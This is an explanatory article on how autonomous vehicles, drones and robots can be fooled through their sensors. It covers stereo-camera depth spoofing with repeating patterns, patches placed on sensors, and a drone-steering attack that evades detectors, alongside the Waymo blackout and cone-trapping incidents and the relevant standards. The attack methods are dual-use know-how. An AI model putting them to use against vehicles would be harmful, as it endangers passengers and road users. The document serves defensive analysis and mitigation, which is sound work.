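Comparing sensors also requires data from the same moment. If lidar data arrive a quarter of a second late, a car crossing at 30 mph appears more than 3 metres behind its position in the camera image. The software may then report two cars, or discard a real one because the sensors seem to disagree.

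Sensors that update at different speeds create a similar gap, because a check that detects a conflict a few seconds late may not prevent the movement that caused it. Common drone autopilots react to their rotation sensors at once but wait for slower satellite readings to reveal an error. Han and Kim presented an attack at VehicleSec '26 that exploits this delay. Given the ability to bias the rotation sensor, the attack steered drones into a chosen area 10 metres in radius more than 85% of the time, without triggering a state-of-the-art attack detector or the autopilots' own safeguards.

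### Cameras that measure depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and estimates distance from the difference between their images. It finds the same point in both images and measures how far the point has shifted sideways, in pixels. The distance is

Z = f × B ÷ d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and d is the sideways shift. If f is 1,000 pixels and B is 20 cm, a shift of 10 pixels means that the object is 20 metres away.

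The software has to match the right points. On a surface with a repeating pattern, such as a fence, it may match one part of the pattern with the next. In the example, a two-pixel error puts the object at either 16.7 or 25 metres, depending on the error's direction. An error that makes an object seem farther away changes the estimated distance more than an equal pixel error that makes it seem closer.

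In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed that attackers can exploit this without designing a pattern against a neural network. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system combining stereo with lidar, and two commercial stereo cameras. On one of the cameras, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was.

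In a driving test with real equipment, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In a simulator, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. These results don't show that it works at motorway speeds, and the study's abstract doesn't give a success rate per encounter. The braking test covers only the error that makes an obstacle seem closer. Making an obstacle seem farther away is potentially worse, because the car may brake too late.

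University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) quotes lead researcher Sara Rampazzi as saying the same errors can happen naturally. Existing defences didn't work. For the matching algorithms, her team developed a check that detects when several matches look about equally good and suppresses the resulting depth errors. They also modified the neural networks to respond differently to repeating patterns.

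A second depth sensor could check the first, but it has to measure distance in a different way, because two identical stereo cameras looking at the same fence could make the same mistake. Adding lidar doesn't guarantee protection either, since one of the systems the researchers found vulnerable combined stereo with lidar.

### Tampering with the sensor

An attacker who can touch a vehicle can alter its sensors instead of the scene. In August 2026, researchers in Munich presented the perspective-shift attack, which does this to both lidar and cameras. According to *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026), the attacker has to place something on the sensor itself.

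If an attacker turned a sensor's view by even one degree, an object 50 metres away would appear about 0.9 metres to one side, enough to make a car seem partly in the next lane. Comparing the sensor's output with another sensor's would reveal the conflict, unless the attacker had altered both in the same way. Comparing successive images from the same sensor would help less, because they would all contain the same error.

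*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* argues that defences against tampering with a camera's optics should include inspecting the optics as well as searching the scene for strange objects. Such an attack continues after the attacker leaves. A robotaxi company can inspect sensors whenever a car returns to the depot, but few private owners would think to do so. Cars could also check themselves between inspections by comparing the measured positions of buildings and other fixed objects with a map.

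### Deciding whether to brake

When sources conflict, a machine has to act before it knows which one is wrong. Let p be the chance that a hazard is real, M the harm from ignoring a real hazard and F the harm from reacting to a false one. Reacting causes less expected harm if

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If ignoring a real stop sign is 50 times as harmful as stopping for a false one, the car should stop whenever the probability that the sign is real is above about 2%. This caution is reasonable, but it also lets an attacker stop the car with only weak evidence of a sign.

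The harm from a false alarm depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, 20 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in about 11 metres and the car behind hits it. If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s², it takes 22 metres to stop, and the car behind stops about 7 metres short of it.

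Limiting how strongly a car responds to a signal can reduce the damage from attacks it fails to detect. MIRAGE, a system presented at VehicleSec '26, checks radio warnings of hard braking against how the sender's vehicle appears to move afterwards. In simulation, it detected 88.3% of false warnings and wrongly rejected 0.9% of genuine ones. It also limits how hard the receiving car brakes, even when it misses an attack, and it reduced the average severity of braking by 75%. Such a limit must still allow full braking when the car's own sensors confirm an obstacle.

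Slowing down early gives the car more time to gather evidence. But if the car stores the signs it detects, slowing down also gives it more chances to store a counterfeit one. The car should therefore use the extra time to check a different source, not just to collect more images from the same camera.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at the dark lights with their hazard lights flashing. Fortune (2025) reported that others stopped in the middle of junctions, so drivers had to swerve around them. The cars blocked streets, and Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

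Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask for confirmation that they are making the safest choice. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that the outage also caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some of the answers.

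Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock primarily to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled traffic lights. That is plausible, since human drivers also struggle when lights fail across a third of a city. But it is the company's own account, and 7,000 successful crossings don't show how many cars got stuck or for how long.

Asking a person works well when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them ask at once. Suppose 30 staff each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they handle 60 a minute. If 90 requests a minute arrive, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait ten minutes. This is a common-cause failure of the fallback, and more accurate cameras would not prevent it.

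Waymo responded by planning a software update that tells its cars about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This makes sense if the information comes from a reliable source, such as the power company. If a car became more willing to cross whenever it saw an unlit traffic light, an attacker could exploit this by hiding a working light from its camera.

Another approach is to refer only ambiguous cases to a human operator, as SHIELD does, a system for drone swarms also presented at VehicleSec '26. Its designers say that one person can't effectively supervise more than about a dozen drones. In simulations with 8 to 32 drones, SHIELD reduced human interventions by 53% and detected over 80% of compromised drones, with fewer than 15% false alarms. Those false alarms could still remove several uncompromised drones from a large swarm.

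### Traffic cones in Denver

Attackers can also easily provoke a stop. Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026, and by early December police had linked one man to about 30 incidents of throwing eggs at its cars, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that he first trapped the cars behind traffic cones.

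*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man who blocked robotaxis with real traffic cones. He had no authority to close the road, but the cars could not have detected that from the cones' appearance. He also pulled his own car in front of the taxis, which would have stopped a human driver too. A human driver could then have moved the cones or driven around them, but the robotaxis treat cones as marking areas they must not enter.

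The company put the total cost at about $2,000, and Tangermann mentions no injuries. The district attorney's office said it didn't believe the man had committed a crime, because there was no damage, but it was still collecting evidence. The law may therefore do little to deter people from stopping robotaxis in this way. The harm would be greater if someone trapped a car on a railway crossing, in front of an ambulance or with a frightened passenger inside.

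A car could consider whether the layout of the cones makes sense, which would be better than teaching it to ignore cones, because most mark real hazards. Roadworks normally leave traffic a way through or close a whole lane, and cones that appear around a car after it has stopped are more likely to be a prank. If the cones look suspicious, the car could ask a person to check its cameras and approve a slow way out. This would take staff time, but a few incidents a week are much easier to handle than thousands of dark traffic lights in one day.

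### What the standards require

No single standard fully covers false visual signals, so carmakers have to combine rules on faults, limitations and attacks.

| Document | What it covers | What it means for visual signals |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a car's electronics | A carmaker that relies on redundant parts has to analyse whether they could fail together |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from the limits of a system that has no fault | Covers cases such as a worn or dirty sign that a working camera misreads, but excludes cybersecurity threats |
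| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life | The carmaker has to identify threats, assess the risks and decide how to treat them |
| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of vehicles' cybersecurity | The carmaker needs an audited system for managing risks and for detecting and responding to attacks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Guidance on arguing, with evidence, that errors in an AI component don't create unreasonable risk |

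The same misreading can therefore fall under different standards depending on its cause. If dirt hides a digit on a speed limit sign, ISO 21448 applies, but if someone covers the digit on purpose, ISO/SAE 21434 applies. The camera records much the same image either way. If a company assigns the standards to separate teams, both may analyse the same weakness, or each may assume the other has dealt with it.

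The cybersecurity rules also leave the choice of protection largely to the manufacturer. UN Regulation 155 gives examples of threats, including false radio messages and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but it doesn't require a particular cross-check between a camera and a map or set a maximum success rate for sign attacks. The EU's AI Act more explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate protection against inputs designed to make a model fail, but most of its requirements don't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle approval rules.

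Rules on fallback are more specific. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on certain roads but may prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds after the prompt before it starts coming to a stop. It turns on its hazard lights and aims to slow by no more than 4 metres per second every second, the gentler rate in the braking example above.

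Ten seconds is enough for a problem the car can anticipate, such as the end of a motorway. It is too long for a conflict over a stop sign 45 metres ahead, which a car at 30 mph reaches in less than three and a half seconds. In that case, the car has to choose a safe action before any person can help.

Driverless trucks in warehouses can usually stop with less risk. ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for them, requires a system that detects people in the truck's path and stops the truck. A forged floor code might send a truck down the wrong aisle, but it should still stop for anyone standing there, because the detection system doesn't depend on the codes the truck uses to navigate.
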